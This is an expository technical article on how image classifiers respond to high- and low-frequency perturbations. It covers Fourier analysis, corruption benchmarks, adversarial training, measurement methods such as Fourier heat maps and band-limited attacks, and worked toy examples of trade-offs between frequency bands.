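# Robustness to high-frequency and low-frequency image perturbations: can one set of features serve for both?

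## Spatial frequency, image perturbations and robust training

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". It is robust to a kind of change if it still returns the right label after that change. The images a classifier meets in use may differ from its training images because of sensor grain in poor light, an out-of-focus lens, fog, or deliberate changes to the pixels. Researchers often sort these changes by spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Grain varies from pixel to pixel, so much of it is high-frequency. Fog varies gradually and is mostly low-frequency. Some training methods that help a classifier with grain do not help it with fog, which raises the question of whether a single set of features (the quantities a network computes from an image and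 bases its label on) can serve for both.

### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, which look like parallel light and dark stripes. Each wave has its own direction, stripe width, strength and position. For an image $x$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write the transform as

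$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-j2\pi(um/M+vn/N)}$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. The pair $(u,v)$ picks out the wave that completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right; past the halfway point the indices repeat the same frequencies with a negative sign. $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its magnitude, the amplitude, gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, fixes where the stripes fall. An inverse formula adds the waves up again and recovers the image exactly. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, and researchers usually transform each one separately.

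MIT's signal processing lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) work through two extreme cases. A uniformly grey image contains only the wave with zero cycles, which is its average brightness. An image that is black except for one bright pixel contains every wave at equal strength. Photographs lie between these extremes. Their low frequencies carry the gradient of a sky, a broad shadow or the rough outline of an animal, while their high frequencies carry fur, grass, the sharpness of edges and any sensor grain.

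Whether a frequency in cycles per image counts as high or low depends on the image's resolution. The finest wave a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so the highest frequency is half the number of pixels across. This limit is 16 cycles per image for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that measure 32 by 32 pixels, and 112 for ImageNet, a much larger collection whose images networks usually take in at 224 by 224. Twelve cycles per image is therefore fine detail in a CIFAR-10 picture, where one cycle spans fewer than three pixels, and fairly coarse structure in an ImageNet picture, where it spans almost nineteen.

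In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency copy and a high-frequency copy. They took the image's Fourier transform, kept the frequencies within a radius of 12 for the first copy and the rest for the second, and transformed both back. To a person, the low-frequency copy looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency copy shows barely anything.

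The transform also lets researchers do bookkeeping by band. Any two different waves are orthogonal: multiply them together pixel by pixel (taking the complex conjugate of one), add up the products, and the total is zero. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, accordingly describe the transform as a change of basis that involves only rotations and reflections of the original coordinates, up to a constant scale. Rotations and reflections leave lengths alone, and this gives Parseval's theorem:

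$$\sum_{m,n}x(m,n)^2=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2$$

The left side is the energy of the image. A perturbation $\delta$, the difference between a changed image and the clean one, can be split into a low-frequency part $\delta_L$ and a high-frequency part $\delta_H$. Because the two parts share no waves, the cross term between them vanishes and $\|\delta\|^2=\|\delta_L\|^2+\|\delta_H\|^2$. If the low part has length 3 and the high part length 4, the whole has length 5, with 36% of its energy in the low band and 64% in the high band. The energies of the bands add up to the total for any number of bands.

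### High and low are relative terms

In photographs, amplitude falls on average as a power of spatial frequency, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight downward line. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* puts the slope of that line between about −0.8 and −1.5 for natural scenes, with a peak at −1.2. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* uses the simpler approximation that amplitude falls as one over frequency, a slope of −1. Individual scenes vary more widely, and *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* reports slopes from −0.20 to −1.74 in the signal of one of the eye's light-sensitive pigments.

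Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a slope of −1.2 in amplitude is −2.4 in energy. On a 32 by 32 image, a wave of 16 cycles has less than 1/700 of the energy of a wave of one cycle. There are many more fine waves than coarse ones, but this offsets less than half of the fall. Of the 1,024 terms in the transform of such an image, only 81 have four cycles or fewer in each direction. The −1.2 slope implies that those 81 terms hold about three quarters of the energy, excluding average brightness.

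Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, has a flat spectrum. It puts the same expected energy into every wave, so only about 8% goes into those 81 terms. Relative to a photograph, it adds little energy at frequencies where the photograph is strong and a great deal where the photograph is weak. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" relative to the spectrum of natural images, and counts Gaussian noise as high-frequency.

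Yin and colleagues found the spectrum of each kind of corruption by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one, taking the Fourier transform of the difference and averaging the amplitudes over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Many kinds of blur are relatively high-frequency perturbations, because the perturbation is the fine detail that blur removes. The energy of fog is mostly at low frequencies. So is that of a contrast change, which they group with fog, although this case is less clear-cut. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average, which amounts to subtracting a faint copy of the image, so the change has much the same spectrum as the photograph itself.

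### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Image changes that arise independently of the classifier, such as fog and sensor noise, are called corruptions. Average accuracy is the natural way to score a classifier on them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct label, averaged over a collection of corruptions.

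To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, searches for a change within a stated size limit that makes one particular model err. The corresponding score measures worst-case performance, counting an image as a success only if no permitted change produces a wrong label. Wang and colleagues define it as the average over images of $\min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\alpha(f(x'),y)$, where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, $d$ a distance, $\epsilon$ the size limit, and $\alpha$ equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

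The two scores can differ widely, even for a simple classifier that decides by a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $w$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ shifts that sum by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$, and an attacker achieves this maximum by aligning the perturbation with $w$. A perturbation in a random direction typically shifts the sum by only about $\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the number of values in the image. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so random noise has to be roughly 55 times as long as the attack to shift the sum as much. The gap also exists in real networks, which are more complicated than weighted sums. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work showing that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

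Researchers usually limit the size of a perturbation by one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for brightness, and people scarcely notice changes this small. Chen and colleagues found that attacks within this limit reduced the accuracy of several ordinarily trained convolutional networks to 0.0%.

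Arguments about frequency depend on the choice of norm. By Parseval's theorem, a limit on a perturbation's $\ell_2$ size is a limit on its total energy, which the attacker can distribute across frequency bands in any way. An $\ell_\infty$ limit has no equivalent in terms of energy, and the $\ell_\infty$ sizes of separate bands do not combine in a fixed way, since two waves of height $a$ can peak at the same pixel and change it by $2a$.

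### Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first fix a perturbation set $S$, the collection of changes that the classifier must withstand, and then look for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

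$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

Neither part can be solved exactly for a real network, so both are approximated in small steps. For each batch of training images, the procedure starts from a random point near each image and computes how the loss would change with every pixel. It moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back inside $S$ if it has left, and repeats. This attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The network then trains on the attacked images with their true labels, and the procedure attacks the next batch using the updated network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 within an $\ell_\infty$ limit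 of 8, both on a scale of 0 to 255. The network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. With ordinary training, their wide network reached 95.2% on clean images.

This formula is meant to protect only against perturbations in the set $S$. Thick fog can shift brightness over much of an image by far more than eight steps, so it falls outside the set that the CIFAR-10 network trained on. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a network does well in fog. Mądry and colleagues called broader notions of visual similarity an important direction for later work.

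Gaussian augmentation is much simpler than adversarial training because it needs no attack. Yin and colleagues use pixel values between 0 and 1. At each training step, they draw a noise level uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\sigma$, add independent Gaussian noise of that level to every pixel in the batch, and clip the results to the same range. They set $\sigma$ to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. At a level of 0.1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 5.5 before clipping, whereas a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a length of about 1.7. Gaussian augmentation thus exposes the network to larger changes than adversarial training does, but the changes are random.

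### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

To provide a common measure of robustness to corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply fifteen types of corruption to the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The resulting benchmarks are called ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
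| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. For fog, the program generates a new cloudy pattern for each image with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for making random textures. The sets are for testing only, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions because this would make a network look more robust than it is.

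For each corruption, they add up the classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The average of the fifteen ratios is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. Yin and colleagues use a normally trained network as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C, so their mCE figures are on a different scale from those of the original benchmark. Their list of corruptions also has speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

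An average over this list gives more weight to fine-grained damage than to smooth changes. Noise and blur make up seven of the fifteen corruptions, while only fog, brightness and contrast are plainly smooth, so a classifier can improve its mCE and still get worse in fog. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which slightly alters the noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* points out that the benchmark contains no occlusions, translations or rotations, all of which are everyday changes.

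### Sensor noise, then fog

Suppose a town uses roadside cameras to tell lorries from cars. Its classifier makes mistakes on grainy night-time pictures, so engineers retrain it with Gaussian augmentation, and those errors drop. In fog, however, the retrained classifier may do worse than the original, as Yin and colleagues found on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The engineers may simply have trained on too narrow a range of image changes, in which case a wider range would produce a classifier that handles both grain and fog. Alternatively, the features that withstand grain may be bound to fail in fog, whatever the training method.

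## Ways to measure how a classifier depends on each frequency band

To explain why the retrained camera classifier does worse in fog, the engineers would need to know how it depends on low and high frequencies. "Depends on" can mean three things. Sensitivity is how much a classifier's output or error changes when someone adds a perturbation of fixed size in a band. Reliance is how much its accuracy depends on the image content already in the band, which researchers test by removing or scrambling that content. Vulnerability is the error an optimised attack can cause by changing only that band.

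Researchers use these words inconsistently, and several papers call a measurement of sensitivity "reliance". The procedure used to obtain a result therefore shows what it means better than the label does.

### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues measure sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to test images. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they construct $U_{i,j}$, a wave with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. Its transform is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror-image position, which belongs to the same wave. The perturbed image is

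$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ is the norm of the perturbation and $r$ is +1 or −1, chosen at random. They perturb each colour channel separately, record the classifier's error, and plot it as the colour of one cell in a grid that has the lowest frequencies at its centre. For CIFAR-10 they used $v=4$ and averaged over 1,000 test images. For ImageNet they used $v=15.7$ and the whole validation set, and showed only the central 63 by 63 cells, which reach 31 cycles per image in each direction.

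Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives the root-mean-square change per pixel. On a 32 by 32 channel, a norm of 4 gives 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 224 by 224 channel, a norm of 15.7 gives about 0.07. The crest of a wave is usually √2 times its root-mean-square height, so the stripes on a CIFAR-10 image reach about 45 of the 255 brightness steps. This is over five times the usual adversarial limit of eight. The stripes are clearly visible, but a person can still recognise the object behind them.

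The choice of $v$ affects what the map can show. When Yin and colleagues raised the norm to 40 on ImageNet, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre, and differences between those frequencies disappeared. Errors on clean images also raise the values on the map. If a network mislabels 13% of clean images, the lowest error on its map will be about 13%, even where the wave has no effect.

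Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, count how often a perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right, so errors on clean images are not attributed to the perturbation. They limit the wave's amplitude instead of its energy, to 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and 20/255 on ImageNet. Their maps place high frequencies at the centre, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' layout.

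Tsuzuku and Sato also give a reason for testing convolutional networks with waves. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the image wraps around at its edges, filtering a wave produces the same wave, with only its strength and position changed. They prove that in a stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps, the input change that most affects the output is a single wave. If the layers skip positions, as many do, it is a mixture of a few waves. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof is only a guide, but the experiments partly support it. One well-chosen wave of height 10/255 changed about 40% of predictions across various architectures, and one of height 20/255 changed about 70%.

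Researchers often reduce a heat map to one number per band. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) counts a CIFAR-10 frequency as low if $|i|+|j|\le 8$ and as high otherwise. The low band then contains 145 of the 1,024 cells, and averaging over them can hide a narrow weakness at one or two cycles per image, where much of fog's energy lies. Even in the full map, each cell covers only a single wave with a random sign. The map cannot show the combined effect of many waves, or whether the classifier uses the image's own content at those frequencies.

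### Band-limited random noise

Fog and sensor grain consist of many waves at once. To imitate this, Yin and colleagues draw Gaussian noise $g$, keep only the part within a band, and rescale the result to a fixed norm:

$$\delta=v\,\frac{\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal F(g))}{\|\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal F(g))\|}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies term by term, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. They used a norm of 8 for each CIFAR-10 channel, which is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 0.25, and varied the width of the band. A square band of width 3 around the lowest frequency has nine terms, so each carries 1/9 of the energy on average, compared with 1/729 at width 27. Widening the band therefore adds new frequencies and weakens the noise at the old ones, so a curve of error against width mixes the two effects.

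Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, instead measure the noise threshold, which is the amount of noise that lowers accuracy to 50%. Their method, critical band masking, comes from research on hearing. They converted ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They then added noise in one of seven bands, each an octave wide (its upper limit is twice its lower one), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Observers, either people or networks, assigned each image to one of 16 categories. A bell-shaped curve fitted to an observer's seven thresholds gives the frequency at which the observer is most sensitive to noise, the width of the sensitive range and the peak sensitivity. The range was one octave wide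 for the 14 people and two to four times as wide for the 76 networks.

A threshold is less arbitrary than the error at one chosen noise level, although the procedure used only four noise levels above zero. Reducing contrast also corrupts the image, and some networks may handle it badly. The larger problem is that Subramanian and colleagues infer that an observer uses the image content in the bands where noise does the most harm. This inference fails if a network is sensitive to noise in a band whose image content it does not use.

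The choice of band makes a large difference even when the perturbation is not optimised. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that random noise made only of low frequencies changed the classifier's labels far more often than ordinary random noise. But testing with band-limited noise, like testing with ordinary noise, reveals little about the worst case.

### Removing or scrambling a band

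Measuring how much a classifier relies on a frequency band requires changing the image's own content. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff, a high-pass filter keeps those above it, and a band-pass filter keeps those between two cutoffs. All three compute $x'=\mathcal F^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal F(x))$ and differ only in the mask $m$. Published cutoffs are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues give the radius of a circle around the lowest frequency, whereas Yin and colleagues give the full width of a square. On a CIFAR-10 image, a low-pass filter of width 16 keeps frequencies only up to about 8 cycles per image in each direction, so it removes much more than one of radius 12.

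A direct way to test a trained network's reliance on a frequency band is to filter that band out of the test images only. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this with a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The network scored 94.4% on unfiltered images, 80.6% after low-pass filtering at width 20, and 46.7% at width 16. A second ResNet-18, trained on images filtered at width 16, scored 91.5% on such images. Most of the information needed for the task therefore survived the filter, but the first network could not make good use of it. It may have relied on the missing detail, or the filtered images may have differed too much from its training images. Filtering at test time alone cannot separate these explanations.

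Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and test images, which measures how much usable information a band contains. On ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, networks trained and tested on severely low-passed images still exceeded 30%, although the images looked like simple globs of colour to a person. With severe high-pass filtering, networks exceeded 50%, although the remaining content was nearly invisible. Both bands evidently contain a good deal of information about the label. These accuracies don't measure how an ordinarily trained network divides its reliance between the bands, because such a network can use both.

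Wang and colleagues trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on complete ones. Networks trained on low-frequency copies scored from 61.7% at a cutoff radius of 4 to 77.1% at a radius of 16. Networks trained on high-frequency copies fit over 93% of their training copies, but at a radius of 8 or more they scored only 9% to 13% on the complete images, which is near chance for ten classes. These results are compatible with the 50% on ImageNet, because Wang and colleagues' high-frequency networks were tested on images with low-frequency content that was absent from their training copies. Those copies had also been rescaled to the normal range of pixel values, so detail that was strong in training was faint in the complete images.

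Filtering leaves a band empty, which is unnatural in itself. Phase scrambling leaves every wave at its original strength and moves its stripes to random positions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, write each term of the transform as an amplitude $A$ and a phase $\phi$, draw a random phase $\phi_r$, and compute

$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big),\qquad x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(A\,e^{i\phi'}\big)$$

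where $\angle$ takes the angle of a complex number. The mask $M$ is 1 where the image should stay intact, 0 where the scrambling should be complete, and in between for a partial effect. Shao and colleagues scrambled training images, to steer networks towards chosen bands. On test images the same operation becomes a measure of reliance, though not a pure one. Removing a wave of amplitude $A$ changes the image by an energy proportional to $A^2$, and giving the wave a random phase changes it by $2A^2$ on average. The scrambled band contains false content as well as lacking the true content, and either could cause an error.

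Accuracy is a coarse measure of how much a network depends on a frequency band, because the network can become much less certain without changing its answer. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) masks seven octave bands one at a time and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. This detects a fall in confidence from 99% to 55%, but it also counts changes that bring the output closer to the correct answer. It is also hard to define what counts as removing an equal amount from each band, because photographs have much more energy at low frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the filtering so that the root-mean-square change to the image is the same for every band.

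### The spectrum of the input gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $J=\nabla_x L$, measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Some papers call it the Jacobian. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of $J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, $x_f$. The proof applies the chain rule to $x=\mathcal F^{-1}x_f$, which gives the gradient with respect to $x_f$ as the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of $\mathcal F^{-1}$ applied to $J$. That adjoint is $\mathcal F$ when the transform is scaled to preserve lengths.

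Krishnamachari and colleagues then add up the power in rings around the lowest frequency:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\mathcal F(J)(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|\mathcal F(J)(u,v)|^2}$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The average of $P_k$ over many images is the network's profile.

A small change to the image changes the loss by approximately the sum of the pixel changes weighted by the gradient $J$, so the gap between random noise and attacks also exists within each band. If $J_b$ is the part of the gradient in band $b$, with $m_b$ terms, an attack of length $\epsilon$ in that band can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon\|J_b\|$, while random noise of the same length changes it by about $1/\sqrt{m_b}$ of that amount.

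Because $P_k$ is a share of the total, it does not depend on the gradient's overall size. Two networks can have identical profiles even if one has gradients ten times as large at every frequency. That network needs a perturbation only a tenth as large to raise its loss by the same amount. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) defines a score that is also independent of gradient size by design. The score is the product of the gradient's magnitudes along a line of frequencies, each raised to a power that falls evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. With three frequencies, it is the magnitude at the lowest frequency divided by the magnitude at the highest.

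The handling of colour can also change the result. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradients of the three colour channels before the transform, while Chan and colleagues transform each channel and then average the magnitudes. If brighter red raises the loss, brighter green lowers it equally and blue has no effect, the averaged gradient is zero and the profile does not show the strong dependence on colour. In both versions, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an image. A wave of norm 4 is a much larger change, so a heat map and a gradient profile of the same network may disagree.

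### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Another approach is to attack the network with no restriction on frequency and see where the perturbation's energy ends up. Shao and colleagues ran PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 on images from 50 ImageNet categories and kept only the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For each perturbation $\tau$ they computed

$$P(u,v)=\tfrac13\sum_{c}|\mathcal F(\tau_c)(u,v)|^2$$

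over the colour channels $c$, reduced this to a curve over distance from the centre, and divided by the total. They describe the reduction as a sum over each ring in one place and as an average in another. The difference is considerable, since a ring at distance $k$ contains roughly $2\pi k$ terms: a flat spectrum gives a rising line when summed and a level one when averaged. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) plots the whole two-dimensional spectrum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each network.

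Yin and colleagues warn that these spectra depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. An $\ell_\infty$ attack usually moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, regardless of the gradient's size, which can add frequencies that the gradient did not contain. For example, if the gradient were a single sine wave, its sign would be a square wave, with about 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at multiples of it. The effect may be modest in practice, because Shao and colleagues obtained very similar profiles from $\ell_2$ attacks, which do not have this side effect.

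A more basic limit is that the spectrum shows only where one successful attack's energy was concentrated, and attacks at other frequencies might also have succeeded. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinarily trained network had more high-frequency energy than photographs do. But they expected that a search limited to low frequencies would also find errors easily, because the same network's heat map showed high error at nearly every frequency.

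Huang and colleagues filtered the finished perturbations and added only the low- or high-frequency part to the clean images. If accuracy still drops, that part is harmful on its own. If accuracy recovers, we can conclude little, because the part is smaller than the original perturbation and the attack never optimised it to work alone.

### Attacks restricted to a band

Vulnerability in a band needs an attack that searches inside the band from the start. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that works with cosine waves and real numbers only. They define

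$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)))$$

where IDCT is the inverse transform and Mask sets the forbidden terms to zero. At every step the attack follows the gradient $\nabla_\delta L(x+\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta),y)$. The mask is part of the function being differentiated, so the attack spends its effort only on permitted frequencies.

On images of 299 by 299 pixels, a low-frequency mask that keeps 128 by 128 frequency terms leaves the attacker 18.3% of the terms. Any mask shrinks the space the attacker searches, which could by itself change the success rate, so Sharma and colleagues compared low-, middle- and high-frequency masks with masks that keep the same number of randomly chosen terms.

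*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measures the smallest change within a group of DCT terms that alters the predicted label. For ImageNet networks, this distance was small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while for CIFAR-10 networks it was more even across the spectrum. With this method, researchers don't have to choose a perturbation size and keep it the same, or otherwise comparable, across bands.

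A band limit can conflict with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A square wave of height $\epsilon$ satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but if the mask keeps only its main frequency, the remaining sine wave has a height of $4\epsilon/\pi$, about 27% over the limit. Clipping it back to $\epsilon$ reintroduces frequencies outside the band, so the researcher has to decide which limit to enforce last. An $\ell_2$ limit avoids this conflict because removing frequencies cannot increase a perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm.

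A successful attack within a frequency band proves that the network is vulnerable there, but it does not show that the network uses the content that photographs normally have in that band. The measured error is a lower limit on the true vulnerability, because the attack may miss perturbations that would work.

### Two small classifiers on which the measures disagree

In a hypothetical example, classifiers A and B each sort their own set of 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images into two classes. Each computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and chooses the class by its sign. The high band consists of the 943 Fourier terms outside the 81 lowest in frequency.

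In A's images, the two classes differ only by a faint high-frequency pattern $p$, which has light and dark swapped in one class. The pattern has length 1, which is about eight brightness steps per pixel, and its energy is spread evenly over the 943 terms. A's weights are $p$, so its weighted sum is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

Each of B's images contains a low-frequency pattern $l$ of length 1, again with its sign reversed in one class. B's weights are $l+2q$, where $q$ is an evenly spread high-frequency pattern of length 1 that none of the images contain, so the weighted sum is again +1 or −1. Ordinary training may not remove the useless $2q$. Gradient descent on a weighted sum only adds multiples of training images to the weights, so a component that no training image contains stays at its starting value unless the method also shrinks all weights.

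| Test in the high band | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing the band | 50% | 100% |
| Error after adding any single wave of norm 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Error after adding random noise of norm 4 | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Share of the gradient's power in the band | 100% | 80% |
| Length of the smallest change that flips the label | 1 | 0.5 |

A depends entirely on the high band, but random noise there does it no harm. Noise of norm 4 typically shifts its sum by $4/\sqrt{943}\approx 0.13$, while an error requires a shift of 1. A well-aimed perturbation of norm 1 is enough to cause that error. B makes no use of its images' high-band content, but an attacker can fool it with a perturbation in that band half as large as the one needed in the low band.

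For classifiers of this kind, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if an attacker may use only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$, the smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one overall. With 1% of the directions, it is about ten times as long. This relation need not hold for a frequency band, because the band's directions are not chosen at random. All of $p$ lies within the high band, so an attacker confined to that band can fool A with as small a change as an unrestricted attacker can.

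Several published interpretations would be wrong about these two classifiers. Chan and colleagues treat a large high-frequency share in the gradient as a sign that the model relies on high-frequency features. By that measure, B would rely 80% on content it never uses. Shao and colleagues interpret perturbation spectra as reliance, which would give the same answer, since the shortest unrestricted attack on B also has 80% of its energy in the high band. Subramanian and colleagues' inference from noise would be wrong about A, because it would suggest that the high band hardly matters to A.

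Reliance and vulnerability can also differ in real networks, which are not weighted sums. Huang and colleagues' network trained on low-passed CIFAR-10 images scored 92.0% on complete images and 91.5% with all frequencies beyond width 16 removed, so it relied almost entirely on low frequencies. PGD within the usual limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.05%, and most of the perturbation's energy was in the same low frequencies.

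## What counts as a trade-off between bands, and when one is unavoidable

Researchers often call it a trade-off when a defence helps with grain but not with fog, but the word covers three different claims. Suppose a camera classifier labels 60% of grainy pictures and 80% of foggy ones correctly. If retraining raises grain accuracy to 75% and leaves fog accuracy at 80%, the result is an uneven gain. If fog accuracy drops to 72%, it is an absolute loss. The conflict is forced if no classifier of a given kind, including those nobody has trained, can reach, say, both 75% on grain and 80% on fog.

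To show an uneven gain or an absolute loss, the engineers need to test the defended network and an undefended one on the same images, and both networks must have the same architecture and training data. They also have to train each version several times, because a two-point drop in accuracy on foggy images is weak evidence of a loss if two ordinary training runs differ by that much.

Comparing robustness is harder when a defence lowers accuracy on clean images, as in Mądry and colleagues' wide network, where it fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Suppose the undefended network scored 90% in light fog and the defended one 85%. The defended network would be less accurate in fog, but fog would lower its accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the undefended network.

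Showing that a trade-off is unavoidable requires a proof, and the claim must specify the kind of classifier, the perturbation set for each band and the accuracy required. Failed training runs cannot establish the claim, because a better method might succeed, but a single classifier that meets the requirements for both bands refutes it. Yin and colleagues measured a drop in fog accuracy after Gaussian augmentation. This is an absolute loss, but it does not show whether another classifier could handle both noise and fog.

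### A hypothetical task with two bands

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, one for its low band and one for its high band. Images of class $y=+1$ are $(3,1)$ and images of class $y=-1$ are $(-3,-1)$. An attacker may change either number, but not both in the same image.

A linear classifier adds up the two numbers with weights $w_{low}$ and $w_{high}$, both positive, and answers with the sign of the sum. Only the ratio $r=w_{high}/w_{low}$ matters, so the sum for an image of class +1 can be written as $3+r$. A low-band change has to be as large as $3+r$ to bring this to zero. A high-band change counts $r$ times as much, so it needs a size of $(3+r)/r$. The classifier thus tolerates any change smaller than

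$$T_{low}=3+r,\qquad T_{high}=1+\frac{3}{r}$$

and multiplying out gives $(T_{low}-3)(T_{high}-1)=3$.

| Weight ratio $r$ | Tolerance in the low band | Tolerance in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |

This is a real trade-off curve, because no linear classifier can gain tolerance in one band without losing some in the other. Moving from $r=1/3$ to $r=3$ reduces absolute tolerance in the high band. Whether the conflict is unavoidable depends on the requirements. If the task requires tolerance of changes up to 3.5 in either band, $r=1$ is sufficient. If it requires 5 in both, no linear classifier can meet the requirement, since $T_{low}>5$ needs $r>2$, which keeps $T_{high}$ below 2.5.

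The training procedure helps determine where on the curve a classifier ends up, even when the data are the same. Gradient descent on a plain weighted sum, starting from zero weights, gives weights in the same 3 to 1 ratio as the images, or $r=1/3$. Networks with two linear convolutional layers also compute a weighted sum of the pixels. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that, on almost all linearly separable datasets, gradient descent moves these networks towards the linear classifier that best withstands perturbations with a limit on every Fourier coefficient. In the two-band task, an attacker under this limit could change both numbers by the same amount, and the best defence is to ignore the high band ($r=0$).

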